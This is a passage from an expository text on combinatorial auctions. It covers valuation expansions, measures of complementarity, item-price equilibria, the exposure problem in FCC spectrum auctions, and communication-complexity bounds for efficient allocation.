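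Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that neither a list of bundle values nor a list of terms is always shorter. An additive valuation needs only m terms, while a list of bundles needs 2^m − 1 entries. But if each single item is worth 1 and every larger bundle is worth nothing, the list of bundles has just m entries, because it can omit bundles worth zero, while all 2^m − 1 terms are non-zero. This example violates free disposal, but the course with n sections shows that valuations with free disposal can also have a non-zero term for every set.

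### Averaging over what a person already holds

The interaction terms measure everything from the empty bundle. The term of +20 for Statistics and Programming is correct for a student with no other courses, but it's too high for one with Econometrics. An alternative is to average over everything else she might hold. The Walsh-Hadamard transform, a version of Fourier analysis for functions of sets, does this. Ordinary Fourier analysis splits a sound into waves of different frequencies, and this version splits a valuation into patterns that switch between +1 and −1 as items enter the bundle:

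v(B) = Σ (−1)^|B ∩ T| c(T), over all sets T, including the empty one

Here |B ∩ T| is the number of items that B and T have in common, and c(T) is the *Fourier coefficient* of T. It counts with a plus sign if B contains an even number of the items in T, and with a minus sign if it contains an odd number. We can calculate each coefficient from the full list of values:

c(T) = (1/2^m) Σ (−1)^|R ∩ T| v(R), over all bundles R

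For the student's three courses, the coefficient of the empty set is 61.875, the average value of all eight bundles. The coefficient of Statistics and Programming is 3.125, a quarter of their average joint effect of 12.5 (the average of +20 and +5). The coefficient of all three courses is 1.875, or 15/8.

If we now drop that last coefficient, the error of 15 is spread evenly over all eight bundles instead of falling on one, so each is wrong by 1.875. The full schedule gets a value of 116.875, and Statistics and Programming get 108.125. Adding Writing to those two brings the value to 126.125, so this pairwise model correctly prefers Writing to Econometrics. No other model made up of a constant and terms for single courses and pairs has a smaller mean squared error.

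The ordinary pairwise model requires only the values of single courses and pairs, while each Fourier coefficient depends on the value of every bundle. The administrator would therefore have to know that the full schedule is worth 115 before he could calculate the Fourier model, which handles that schedule better. In practice, he would have to estimate the coefficients from a sample of bundles, including some large ones.

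A valuation is *Fourier-sparse* if only a few of its coefficients are non-zero, which depends on the expansion used. Weissteiner and colleagues compare the Walsh-Hadamard coefficients with the ordinary interaction terms and with a third expansion that starts from the full bundle and records what a person loses when items are missing. Suppose having at least one of n sections is worth 1 and extra sections add nothing. This valuation has 2^n − 1 non-zero interaction terms but only two non-zero terms in the third expansion, which are 1 for the full set and −1 if every section is missing.

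They tested the expansions on simulated spectrum auctions with 18 licences, which have 262,144 possible bundles. In one type of auction, 200 terms were enough to reproduce each bidder's valuation exactly. In another, where complementarities came from licences being close together, no expansion was exact with 200 terms, but the Walsh-Hadamard version came closest. For national bidders, its root mean square error over all bundles was 26, compared with 96 for the interaction terms. Keeping the 200 largest interaction terms instead of the 100 largest increased the error from 78 to 96. As in the Writing example, large terms partly cancel each other, so including more of them can make the result worse. The simulator's formulas may be simpler than the valuations of real companies.

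Finding the important coefficients without knowing the full valuation is much harder. In the first type of auction, an algorithm needed 102,000 value queries, 39 per cent of all bundles, to find the 90 best coefficients. Weissteiner and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on each bidder's answers to a small number of value queries and applied Fourier analysis to the network, which they could query as often as they liked. Each bidder answered 100 queries in the 18-licence auctions and 500 in a larger type with 98 licences.

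This hybrid achieved 99.97 per cent of the highest possible total value in the first type of auction, compared with 99.17 per cent for a similar method that used only neural networks. With 98 licences, the figures were 96.63 and 95.32 per cent. In the second type, where the valuations aren't sparse, the two methods performed about equally well.

Simple structure also helps when a person compares bundles instead of reporting their values. Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, study how many randomly drawn bundles a person has to compare before an algorithm can predict which of two new bundles she prefers. If her valuation over m items is submodular, they can guarantee good predictions only for pairs of bundles whose values differ by a factor of at least about √m. If interactions involve at most k items, the guarantee requires no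 such gap, and the number of sample bundles grows roughly as m^k. For Fourier-sparse valuations, the number of sample bundles grows in proportion to the number of coefficients that may be non-zero.

### Measuring how much complementarity there is

The size of the largest non-zero term is a poor measure of complementarity, because the n interchangeable sections have terms of every size but are not complements. Researchers have proposed several better measures that treat complements and substitutes differently. This distinction matters because complements are the main obstacle to finding a good allocation quickly.

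The simplest model allows only positive interactions. We can draw a valuation as a *hypergraph*, a network in which a link may join any number of points. Each item is a point, and each set with a non-zero interaction term is a link with that term as its weight. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the bonuses form a *positive hypergraph*, in which no weight is negative. The hypergraph's *rank* r is the size of the largest set with a bonus. They note that allowing negative weights would make any useful guarantee impossible unless P = NP.

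Positive hypergraphs exclude some supermodular valuations as well as valuations with substitutes. In an example from Weissteiner and colleagues, any one of three items is worth 1, any two are worth 3, and all three are worth 5. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 2, so the valuation is supermodular. The single-item terms sum to 3 and the pairwise terms sum to 3, so the term for all three items must be −1 to bring the total to 5.

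Abraham and colleagues can do much better than their general guarantee of 1/r when all bonuses are for pairs and we can draw the pairs as links on a flat map without crossings, as we usually can for licences in neighbouring regions. For any fixed margin of error, they can then get that close to the highest total value in polynomial time, with payments that make honest reports best for every bidder.

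Feige and colleagues' hierarchy, *maximum over positive hypergraphs*, allows substitutes by giving each bundle the highest value that any of several positive hypergraphs assigns it. The student's two plans were an example at level 2. The signs of her interaction terms also show that her valuation is at level 2 or lower. Feige and colleagues prove that this is true of any valuation with free disposal whose positive terms are all for single items or pairs, however large the sets with negative terms are. Her only positive interaction is between Statistics and Programming, so the negative term for all three courses doesn't raise her level above 2.

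Their algorithm first solves a version of the problem in which bidders can receive fractions of bundles, which is easy with demand queries. It then converts the fractional solution into a real allocation whose total value, at level k, is at least 1/(k + 1) of the highest possible. The level also limits the loss in a simple auction that sells each item separately to its highest bidder at the price of the bid. When no bidder wants to change strategy, the total value is at least 1/(2k) of the highest possible.

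A third measure, the supermodular degree, counts how many other items can raise an item's marginal value. Feige and Izsak introduced it for valuations that are mostly submodular, such as those of a shoe buyer who values each extra pair less than the last but values a left shoe much more with its right shoe. At degree d, their algorithm achieves at least 1/(d + 2) of the highest possible total value. It needs information about which items can raise each other's marginal values, but otherwise uses only value queries, which are less demanding than the demand queries in the other algorithm.

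Counting items this way can exaggerate the problem. Chen, Teng and Zhang (2018), in *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity*, describe a customer to whom any one of m items is worth nothing and any larger bundle is worth 1. Every item can make every other one valuable, so the supermodular degree is m − 1, the highest possible. But once she has one item, a second doesn't make any further item more useful. Their alternative, *supermodular width*, is the size of the largest set that, possibly in the presence of other items, raises some item's marginal value by more than any smaller part of the set could. It is 1 for this customer. Width is never greater than degree, and Chen and colleagues prove the same guarantee of 1/(d + 2) for valuations of width d.

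The measures can differ greatly for the same valuation. In this table, m is at least 3.

| Valuation | Largest set with a non-zero term | Maximum over positive hypergraphs | Supermodular degree | Supermodular width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's three courses | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of m items is worth 1 | m | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two or more of m items are worth 1 | m | 2 | m − 1 | 1 |
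| Every pair among m items adds 1 | 2 | 2 | m − 1 | m − 1 |
| Only a particular set of r items is useful | r | r | r − 1 | r − 1 |

For the student, degree, width and the hypergraph level all give a guarantee of a third. For 20 items in which every pair adds 1, the hypergraph level still gives a third, but degree and width give only 1/21. These are worst-case guarantees, and an algorithm may do much better on a typical problem.

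The best measure of complementarity also depends on what the allocation is for. *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for a Buyer with Complements* studies a seller maximising revenue from one buyer, and measures complementarity by d, the largest number of activities that require the same item. The seller can earn a share of the maximum revenue proportional to 1/d, either by pricing the items separately or by selling all of them as one bundle. Neither supermodular degree nor the rank of a positive hypergraph gives a comparably useful guarantee in this setting.

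### Merging complementary items

In October 2026, Pyne and colleagues proposed a model in which complements disappear if we redefine the items. Each person has a list of non-overlapping sets of complementary items, and merging each set into a single item makes the person's valuation submodular. For example, two autumn courses that a student needs for a spring course become one package, and the value a package adds never rises as the student gets other packages.

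These results are for the simplest version, in which each additional package adds either 0 or 1. Suppose a student wants either A and B together or C and D together, and gains nothing from a second package. The only non-zero interaction terms are +1 for AB, +1 for CD and −1 for ABCD. The last term involves four items, so the valuation isn't pairwise, but listing the two packages and saying "either one" describes it completely.

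The model doesn't fit the student in the course table, because it assumes a package is worth nothing until it is complete, whereas Statistics and Programming are worth 40 and 50 on their own. Merging the two courses into one item would leave a submodular valuation, in which the package adds 110 to an empty schedule and 80 to one with Econometrics, but it would discard their separate values. The model also doesn't allow packages to overlap, which excludes cases such as a student who needs the same mathematics course for two different specialisations.

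Merging items for each person doesn't make the allocation problem easy either, because people may want to merge different items, so their packages can partly overlap. If all the packages are single items, fast algorithms can find the efficient allocation. With packages of two, Pyne and colleagues prove that guaranteeing more than 3555/3556 of the highest total value is NP-hard. This doesn't rule out very good approximations, but their algorithm guarantees only 1/k of the highest total value when packages contain at most k items, which is half for pairs. That is slightly better than the 1/(k + 1) guarantee that follows from placing these valuations at level k of the hypergraph hierarchy.

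## What goes wrong when values are collected item by item

The simplest way to collect preferences is to ask everyone for one number per item and give each item to whoever reports the highest. This finds the efficient allocation when all valuations are additive, but it can fail badly with only two buyers and two items:

| | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Buyer 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

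Buyer 1 is single-minded, meaning he values only the pair. Buyer 2 has unit demand, meaning she values either item but gains nothing from a second. The efficient allocation gives both items to buyer 1, for a total value of 12. If buyer 2 gets anything, the total is 8.

### No correct answer

If someone asks buyer 1 what A is worth to him, he could truthfully say 0, because A is useless alone, or 12, because A adds 12 if he already has B. He might instead report 6 for each item, which adds up to the right value for the pair. But buyer 2 truthfully reports 8 for each item, so she gets both. Her reports add up to 16, but the pair is worth only 8 to her, while it is worth 12 to buyer 1.

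Buyer 1 could win both items by reporting 9 for each, but this gives the right result only because of buyer 2's particular values. Against a rival with an additive valuation of 8.50 for each item, the same reports would win him a pair that is worth 17 to the rival and 12 to him. No two reports give the right result against every rival, because the value of each item to him depends on whether he gets the other.

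The student in the course table has a milder version of this problem. Suppose again that she and her classmate compete for one seat in each course, and that the classmate values Statistics at 45, Programming at 45 and Econometrics at 30. If she reports what each course is worth on its own (40, 50 and 35), she gets Programming and Econometrics, and the two students' combined value is 130 instead of the efficient 140. If she reports what each course would add to the other two (30, 55 and 5), she gets only Programming, and the combined value is 125.

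She would get the efficient schedule, Statistics and Programming, by reporting 60, 70 and 5. These are the marginal values for a student who expects to take those two courses, but that expectation could be wrong. Suppose a third student would pay 80 for Programming and wants nothing else. The first student would then lose Programming but still win Statistics with her report of 60. Statistics alone is worth only 40 to her, while the classmate values it at 45. The total value would be 150, compared with 160 under the best allocation, which gives Statistics to the classmate and Econometrics to her.

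### No price per item

A seller could avoid asking for values by setting a price for each item, letting people choose what to buy, and adjusting the prices until their choices no longer conflict. Economists call the outcome a *Walrasian equilibrium*. It consists of one price per item and an allocation in which everyone gets a bundle they like best at those prices, and any unsold item has a price of zero.

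Such an allocation is efficient. Each person gains at least as much from their own bundle as from the one they would get in any other allocation. When we add up these gains, the prices cancel, which leaves a comparison of total values.

In the two-buyer example, the equilibrium prices would therefore have to lead buyer 1 to buy both items and buyer 2 to buy nothing. Buyer 2 buys nothing only if each item costs at least 8, which makes the pair cost at least 16, but buyer 1 will pay at most 12. So no per-item prices support the efficient allocation, even if the seller knows both valuations perfectly. Bundle prices would support it, because if each item cost 8 and the pair cost 10, buyer 1 would buy the pair and buyer 2 would buy nothing.

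Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, describe a general test, which they credit to Bikhchandani and Mamer. Equilibrium prices exist exactly when letting people receive fractions of items would not increase the highest possible total value. In the example, buyer 1 could take half of the pair, worth 6, and buyer 2 could take half of each item, which makes one item and is worth 8. The total of 14 is higher than the 12 possible with whole items, so there are no equilibrium prices.

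### The exposure problem

Many governments sell spectrum licences in a *simultaneous ascending auction*, in which all the licences are on sale at once and companies bid on each one separately. The highest bid on each licence stands until someone raises it, and the auction ends when nobody wants to raise any bid.

This suits buyer 2. She can bid on whichever item is cheaper and move to the other if buyer 1 outbids her, so she never risks paying for two. Buyer 1 needs to win both items, and he has to bid on each before he knows whether he will win the other. Suppose the two take turns, bids rise in steps of 1, and buyer 2 bids whenever she leads on neither item and could still gain. The table starts when buyer 1 leads on both items at 5.

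| Latest bid | Highest bid on A | Highest bid on B | Buyer 1's gain if the auction ended now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 bids 5 on B | 5 (buyer 1) | 5 (buyer 1) | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Buyer 2 bids 6 on A | 6 (buyer 2) | 5 (buyer 1) | −5 |
| Buyer 1 bids 7 on A | 7 (buyer 1) | 5 (buyer 1) | 12 − 12 = 0 |
| Buyer 2 bids 6 on B | 7 (buyer 1) | 6 (buyer 2) | −7 |
| Buyer 1 bids 7 on B | 7 (buyer 1) | 7 (buyer 1) | 12 − 14 = −2 |

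Buyer 2 would now have to bid 8, which is all an item is worth to her, so she stops. Buyer 1 has paid 14 for a pair worth 12. Each of his last two bids made sense at the time. Before the final bid, for example, he could stop and lose 7 or bid again and lose 2. But he would have done better not to bid at all. In that case buyer 2 would have bought one item for 1, and the total value would have been 8.

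Economists call this the *exposure problem*. A bidder who wants complements must bid more for an item than it is worth alone to try to win its partner, and may win only one of them. The risk can still be worth taking, because he usually doesn't know what his rivals will pay. If an item were worth only 4 to buyer 2, she would give up when he led the bidding on both items at 3 each, and he would gain 6. But a cautious bidder may stay out or stop early, so prices can be low and the items can go to buyers who value them less.

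Two companies can also expose each other to losses. *Synergies in Wireless Telephony* describes companies that need the same licence to complete different sets. Both are willing to pay more for it than it is worth alone, and the loser may be left with other licences that cost more than they are worth without it. Some economists called this "mutually destructive bidding".

Auctioneers can reduce the risk by letting bidders withdraw. Goeree, Holt and Ledyard (2007), in *An Experimental Comparison of Flexible and Tiered Package Bidding*, tested an auction in which a bidder could withdraw in at most two rounds. If nobody else then bought the licence, he paid a penalty of 25 per cent of his bid. Under this rule, buyer 1 could withdraw his bid of 7 on A and pay 1.75 instead of 7. But A would go unsold, and the total value would still be 8.

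### When item prices do work

A higher price for B can make Buyer 1 regret his bid on A. This can't happen under the gross substitutes condition, in which raising the price of some items never lowers the demand for others. Kelso and Crawford proved in 1982 that if every valuation meets this condition and has free disposal, a Walrasian equilibrium exists.

Their argument follows an ascending auction in which prices start at zero and everyone bids for the bundle they like best at the current prices. When a buyer is outbid on an item, she still wants the other items she leads on, because their prices have not changed. Nobody wants to take back a bid, so every item that has received one keeps a buyer. When the bidding stops, everyone has a bundle they like best, to within the smallest allowed bid increase, and the unsold items still cost nothing.

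According to the lecture slides *Auctions with Multiple Objects*, Paul Milgrom proved in 2000 that a bidder in a simultaneous ascending auction can always bid for her favourite bundle at current prices, without being stuck with an earlier bid, if and only if the items are substitutes. In the fourth row of the table, Buyer 1 cannot do this. The pair would now cost him 14, so he would prefer to buy nothing, but he is committed to paying 7 for A.

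Gul and Stacchetti prove a converse of Kelso and Crawford's result. If a buyer's valuation has free disposal but fails the gross substitutes condition, there are always other buyers with unit demand whose presence leaves the market with no equilibrium. Yang's *On the Maximal Domain Theorem* (2015) replaces a false claim in their proof with a correct one and shows that a single rival is enough if that rival can have any gross substitutes valuation.

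With two complements, such a rival is easy to construct. Suppose Econometrics is full, and the student wants the last seats in Statistics and Programming, which are worth 40 and 50 to her separately and 110 together. A rival has time for only one more course and would pay 55 for Statistics or 65 for Programming. Giving the student both seats is efficient, since splitting them would yield only 105. But the rival stays out only if Statistics costs at least 55 and Programming at least 65, a total of 120, and the student will pay at most 110. The same method works for any two complements, provided the rival's value for each item exceeds the student's separate value by between half of the complementary bonus and all of it. Here the bonus is 20 and the rival offers 15 more for each course.

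We can't relax the condition, in the sense that no wider class of valuations that includes unit demand guarantees equilibrium prices for every combination of buyers. A particular market with complements may still have equilibrium prices. When the student competes with her additive classmate for all three courses, the classmate's values are equilibrium prices, because the student buys Statistics and Programming and the classmate is willing to take Econometrics. Similarly, if two people want A and B only as a pair, and value the pair at 12 and 10, then 5.50 is an equilibrium price for each item, because the first person buys both and the second buys neither.

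Jagadeesan and Teytelboym (2025) also point out in *Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods* that the condition is necessary only for classes of valuations that are "invariant", a technical term they define. Still, a seller who doesn't know in advance what people want can rely on item prices only under a condition that Nisan and Segal (2006) call "very restrictive" in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*.

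### Evidence from spectrum auctions

How much this matters depends on how strong the complements are. When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) planned its first large sales of mobile-phone frequencies in the 1990s, some economists wanted it to accept all-or-nothing bids for sets of licences. Others thought the complements were too weak to justify the extra complexity, and the FCC decided to take bids on each licence separately.

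Ausubel, Cramton, McAfee and McMillan examined the results of two auctions of wireless licences in *Synergies in Wireless Telephony* (1997). The first auction, which ended in March 1995, offered 99 licences in large regions. The second, which ended in May 1996, offered one licence in each of 493 smaller areas. Six features of the market, such as population density, income and the amount of competition, accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in licences' price per resident in the first auction and 52 per cent in the second.

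They then added a measure of complements, the share of the neighbouring population living in areas where the highest losing bidder won a licence in the same auction. A share 25 percentage points higher went with a price about 25 per cent higher in the first auction and about 10 per cent higher in the second. The same measure for the winning bidder had no clear effect. Winners therefore didn't pay extra to complete a cluster unless their closest rival also had licences nearby.

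The four economists concluded that the FCC had been right to sell the licences one by one. Several companies had assembled large connected areas, and none had withdrawn bids because an attempt to do so had failed. NextWave, the largest bidder in the second auction, spent nearly $5 billion on major cities scattered around the country, which would make little sense if neighbouring licences were strong complements. The economists acknowledged, though, that a limit on the number of licences per company may have influenced NextWave's choice.

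This evidence is indirect because it can't show what companies would have bid without the risk of exposure. The smaller areas in the second auction should have been stronger complements, but the estimated effect was weaker. One possible reason is that exposure made bidders more cautious, but the economists thought this implausible because prices were about 80 per cent higher than in the first auction. They disclose that they advised the FCC and some of the bidders during the auctions.

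*Hierarchical Package Bidding* (2017) mentions an auction of frequencies for air-to-ground communication in which a block with three times the bandwidth of a smaller one sold for about 4.5 times as much. It also argues that the exposure risk would make it virtually impossible for a new company to build a nationwide network by bidding on single licences in the FCC's 700 MHz auction.

### Testing the exposure problem in the laboratory

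In a laboratory, researchers assign the valuations, so they know which allocation is efficient. Goeree and colleagues ran 20 sessions for the FCC, each with six auctions for real money. The participants at the California Institute of Technology had taken part in similar experiments before and earned $36 on average.

Each auction had 18 licences and seven bidders. One "national" bidder wanted up to 12 licences, and six "regional" bidders with overlapping areas of interest could each win up to four. Every extra licence raised the value of each licence a bidder held by 20 per cent of its original value. A national bidder with all 12 licences therefore valued them at 3.2 times the sum of their separate values.

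In some sessions, participants could bid only on single licences. In others, they could also bid on any package they liked, or on a few packages the auctioneer had chosen in advance.

| | Single licences only | Any package | Fixed packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value, as a share of the highest possible | 85.1% | 89.7% | 92.9–94.0% |
| Revenue, as a share of the same maximum | 65.6% | 70.8% | 76.5–77.9% |
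| Unsold licences, out of 18 | 2.1 | 1.0 | almost none |

The national bidder lost money on average in the auctions for single licences, and often won too few of them. In four auctions where the efficient allocation gave it 12, 12, 12 and 11 licences, it won 7, 2, 5 and 1. When bidders had the same values but could bid on any package, it won all 12 licences each time.

The auctions with fixed packages did significantly better than those for single licences. The gap of 4.6 percentage points between single licences and free choice of packages was not statistically significant, with only five sessions of each kind. The researchers made the complements large to create a serious exposure problem, so the experiment shows what can happen when complements are strong, but not how often they are that strong in real auctions.

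Goeree and Holt (2008), in *Hierarchical package bidding*, compared auction formats under complements of varying strength, which led the FCC to use fixed packages in part of its 700 MHz auction. Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2012), in *On the impact of package selection in combinatorial auctions*, repeated some of these experiments and got similar overall results, but found that the main source of inefficiency in all the formats they tested was the bidders' choice of packages. Most bidders picked a few packages early and paid little attention to the rest.

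### The case for asking item by item

That finding is also a reason to keep bidding simple. A bidder who considers 18 licences separately has to think about 18 values, but there are 262,143 possible packages. If people will consider only a handful of packages anyway, letting them bid on every one may help less than it seems to.

Collecting values item by item also loses little when interactions are weak. Suppose an administrator adds up everyone's item values and chooses the allocation with the highest total. The loss is at most the amount by which the reports undervalue the efficient allocation, plus the amount by which they overvalue the chosen one. The student's separate values undervalue Statistics and Programming by 20 and are correct for Programming and Econometrics, the pair she would get, so the loss is at most 20. The actual loss is 10 out of 140. If all the errors are a few dollars,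 the loss is a few dollars per person.

Ascending auctions extend this advantage to many strong substitutes, as long as buyers can respond to prices. Buyer 2's two reports of 8 would win her an item she can't use, but in an ascending auction she stops bidding once she has the highest bid on one. Complements are harder to handle, because a buyer like buyer 1 needs to win several items at once.

A seller can sometimes remove complements by defining the items well. The regions in the first FCC auction followed trading areas, so many of the places that companies would most want to combine were already in the same licence. In the two-buyer example, selling A and B only as a pair would give them to buyer 1, which is efficient. This works less well when buyers disagree about which items belong together. If one person valued A at 8 and another valued B at 8, selling only the pair would yield a total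 value of 12 instead of 16.

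## How much information an efficient allocation requires

Suppose an administrator has 25 courses to allocate. If he knows that every student's valuation is additive, each student has to report 25 numbers. If pairs of courses can interact, a complete description takes 325 numbers, and if sets of three can interact too, it takes 2,625. If sets of any size can interact, each student has to report values for all 33,554,431 bundles, which would take more than ten years at one bundle every ten seconds, day and night.

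The administrator doesn't need complete descriptions of people's valuations to find an efficient allocation. Four questions were enough for the student and her additive classmate. But Nisan and Segal prove that no procedure can always find such a shortcut, because for some pairs of people, finding the efficient allocation takes as many numbers as describing one person's valuation in full.

### Why no procedure always finds a shortcut

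The theorem covers every procedure in which people exchange honest messages. These may be values, choices at given prices, comparisons or anything else, and each message can depend on the sender's own valuation and on all earlier messages. The *transcript* is the complete record of the messages, and it determines the allocation because the administrator has no other information.

The proof uses pairs of people for whom every allocation is equally good. For any valuation v, the *dual* valuation gives each bundle B this value:

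dual(B) = v(all items) − v(all items except B)

This is the value B adds for someone with valuation v who already has every other item. The student in the course table has the following dual.

| Bundle | S | P | E | SP | SE | PE | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's value | 40 | 50 | 35 | 110 | 60 | 85 | 115 |
| Dual value | 30 | 55 | 5 | 80 | 65 | 75 | 115 |

If a rival has the dual valuation, every division of the three courses has a total value of 115. For example, giving the student Statistics and Programming and the rival Econometrics yields 110 + 5 = 115, while giving the student only Programming and the rival the other two yields 50 + 65 = 115.

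Now take a second student, whose valuation differs only in that Statistics and Programming together are worth 100 to him instead of 110. His dual differs from hers only in that Econometrics is worth 15 instead of 5. Suppose some procedure produced the same transcript for the first student facing her dual as for the second student facing his. It would then also produce that transcript if we swapped the rivals, because at every step the person whose turn it is has seen the same messages and has a valuation that leads to the next message in the shared transcript.

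So all four pairings would end with the same allocation. But when the first student faces the second student's dual, giving her Statistics and Programming yields 110 + 15 = 125, and every other allocation yields 115. When the second student faces the first student's dual, giving him those two courses yields 100 + 5 = 105, and every other allocation still yields 115. No allocation is efficient in both cases, so the two transcripts must differ.

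The argument works for any two valuations v and v′. When v faces the dual of v′, giving bundle B to the first person yields a total value of v(B) + v′(all items) − v′(B), so an efficient allocation maximizes v(B) − v′(B). When v′ faces the dual of v, an efficient allocation minimizes this difference. The same bundle can be efficient in both cases only if the difference is equal for all bundles. The difference is zero for the empty bundle, so v and v′ would have to be identical.

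Every valuation therefore needs its own transcript. Since a valuation consists of 2^m − 1 numbers that can vary independently, the transcript must contain at least that many numbers. A protocol could otherwise evade this bound by packing all the values into the digits of one very long number, but Nisan and Segal rule this out by counting only messages in which a small error has a small effect on the meaning.

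With two people, this minimum is enough, because one can report all their values and the other can then pick the efficient allocation. The minimum still applies with more people, since the others may not want anything.

Even a friend who knew both valuations would need just as many numbers to prove to the administrator that an allocation was efficient. Nisan and Segal explain this in terms of prices. When a procedure has found an efficient allocation, several valuations may still be possible for each person. We can set her price for each bundle at the most by which its value could exceed that of the bundle she gets, under any of those valuations. She then can't gain by switching, and Nisan and Segal prove that the chosen allocation also brings in the most revenue at these prices. Any procedure that finds an efficient allocation thus reveals supporting prices. In general it must reveal a separate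 price for every bundle, and these prices may differ from person to person.

### Settling for part of the value

An administrator might accept an allocation that is good but not necessarily efficient. With two people, he needs only two numbers, the value each person places on all the items together. He can then give everything to whoever reports the higher value. Neither person can get more value from some of the items than from all of them, so this achieves at least half of the highest possible total value.

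Guaranteeing more than half is much harder. Nisan and Segal prove that with m items it takes at least C(m, m/2) bits, the number of ways to choose half of the items. That is about 2.7 million bits for 24 items and 138 billion for 40, which they calculate would take a typist 164 years of continuous work.

The proof considers people who value a bundle at 0 if it contains fewer than half of the items and at 1 if it contains more than half. Each bundle of exactly half the items is worth either 0 or 1, so describing one such valuation takes a yes or no for each of these bundles. The dual of such a valuation has the same form. Totals can only be 0, 1 or 2, so any inefficient allocation achieves at most half of the highest total. A procedure that always achieves more than half must therefore always find an efficient allocation, and by the earlier argument each valuation again has its own transcript.

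With n people and m items, giving everything to the highest bidder guarantees 1/n of the highest possible total value. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more requires communicating a number of bits that grows exponentially with m/(2n²). Their bound is useful only when there are many more items than people; for three people and 25 items, it is less than one bit. When there are many people, some simple methods guarantee more than 1/n. In one that Nisan and Segal describe, each person names the bundle with the highest value relative to the square root of its size. The person with the highest ratio wins that bundle and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining items. This guarantees 1/√m of the highest possible total, or a fifth for 25 items.

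Finding an efficient allocation can still require a lot of information when valuations are submodular, meaning that marginal values decrease. The dual of a submodular valuation is submodular only if both are additive, because taking the dual turns substitutes into complements. Nisan and Segal therefore construct submodular valuations for which every efficient allocation gives each of two people exactly half of the items. With four items, for example, one item is worth 0.5, a pair is worth between 0.75 and 1, and three or more are worth 1. The values of the half-size bundles can vary almost independently, so finding an efficient allocation of m items takes at least C(m, m/2) − 1 numbers. With 24 items, even guaranteeing more than 98 per cent of the highest total value takes about 2.7 million bits. Guaranteeing half of the highest total takes only one number per person for each item, using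 Lehmann and colleagues' method of allocating items one at a time.

Gross substitutes valuations avoid the problem because prices for single items can support an efficient allocation. Nisan and Segal describe a procedure that finds such an allocation with polynomial communication, meaning that the amount of communication grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of people and items. At each step, the auctioneer announces a price for every item and a target gain for every person. Anyone who can beat their target names a bundle that does so, and the auctioneer uses the answer to rule out many combinations of prices and targets. Ten times more precision adds a limited number of steps to this procedure, whereas making the price steps in an ascending auction ten times smaller can multiply the number of rounds by ten.

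The difference between exact and approximate answers is especially large for identical items, such as interchangeable seats. With m items, finding an exactly efficient allocation takes m numbers in the worst case, as many as one person would need to report the value of every quantity from one to m. For any fixed margin of error, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of m.

In *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues summarise the best guarantees possible with polynomial communication when people report honestly. The table combines these with the results above. For general, subadditive and XOS valuations, the shares match known upper limits, at least up to a constant factor.

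| Valuations | Exact efficiency in the worst case | Share guaranteed with polynomial communication |
|---|---|---|
| General, with free disposal | 2^m − 1 numbers | 1/n or about 1/√m, whichever is larger |
| Subadditive | Exponential | 1/2 |
| XOS | Exponential | 63% |
| Submodular | At least C(m, m/2) − 1 numbers | At least 63%, since they are also XOS |
| Gross substitutes | Polynomial | As close to 100% as desired |

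Guarantees are weaker if the procedure must also make honesty the best strategy. With n bidders, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments multiply the communication by at most n + 1, because the auctioneer has to solve the problem again without each bidder in turn. But they generally fail to make honesty the best strategy when he finds a good allocation rather than the best one. For XOS valuations, the best known procedures that make honesty the best strategy fall short of the highest possible total value by a factor that grows very slowly with the number of items if they use random choices, and by a much larger factor if they don't.

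Christodoulou and colleagues also study cases in which only two people can receive each item. This restriction raises the possible share for XOS valuations from 63 to 75 per cent. It doesn't help for general valuations, even if no two people compete for more than one item, except when the network of rivals has no loops. Then someone with only one rival can report the value of their one contested item. The rival can use that to work out how much the next contested item would add to the combined value of that branch of the network, and pass on one number in turn. This finds an efficient allocation with very little communication.

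### Learning a valuation with limited interactions

The proofs work because a valuation can be arbitrarily irregular. If interactions involve at most k items, the administrator can ask for the value of every bundle of up to k items and find each interaction term by subtraction. For a pairwise valuation of 25 courses, he asks about the single courses and the pairs, which takes 325 questions, and can then calculate the value of all 33,554,431 bundles. For a bundle of b items, the calculation simplifies to:

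(sum of its pairs' values) − (b − 2) × (sum of its single values)

If the largest set of interacting items has a fixed size k, the number of questions is polynomial in the number of items. Conitzer and colleagues show that this stops being true if k grows with the number of items, however slowly, and the auctioneer can ask only for values.

The procedure also assumes exact answers. Suppose each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. A pair term combines three answers, so its error has a standard deviation of 5 × √3, or about 8.7. A triple term combines seven, for example SPE − SP − SE − PE + S + P + E, so its error has a standard deviation of 5 × √7, or about 13.2. The student's true triple term is −15, so if the errors are normally distributed, the estimate has about a one in eight chance of having the wrong sign.

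Errors grow further when the administrator adds the terms to predict the value of a larger bundle, because he uses the same answers several times. For a schedule of five courses, the typical errors from noise alone are as follows.

| How he gets the value of the schedule | Answers used | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the whole schedule | 1 | 5.0 |
| Adds up single values | 5 | 11.2 |
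| Uses terms up to pairs | 15 | 37.1 |
| Uses terms up to triples | 25 | 48.7 |

Suppose a student's valuation is exactly pairwise and her answers contain random errors. The additive prediction for a five-course schedule leaves out ten pair terms, but it is still more accurate on average than the pairwise prediction unless those terms sum to more than about 35 or less than about −35. A more complete model can therefore predict less accurately when people are unsure of their values. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers reduces random errors, but not a mistake the student makes every time. Another remedy is to ask about some large bundles directly and fit a model to all the answers together.

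Once the administrator has the terms, he still has to find the best allocation, which is NP-hard even with pairwise terms, as the example of the clashing courses showed. Nisan and Segal nevertheless consider communication the more serious obstacle in practice. NP-hardness concerns how computing time grows as problems get larger, and by 2005 computers could already find optimal allocations with hundreds of items and thousands of bids. The limits on communication apply to any given number of items, however fast the computer, and don't depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

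### Other valuations that a few questions reveal

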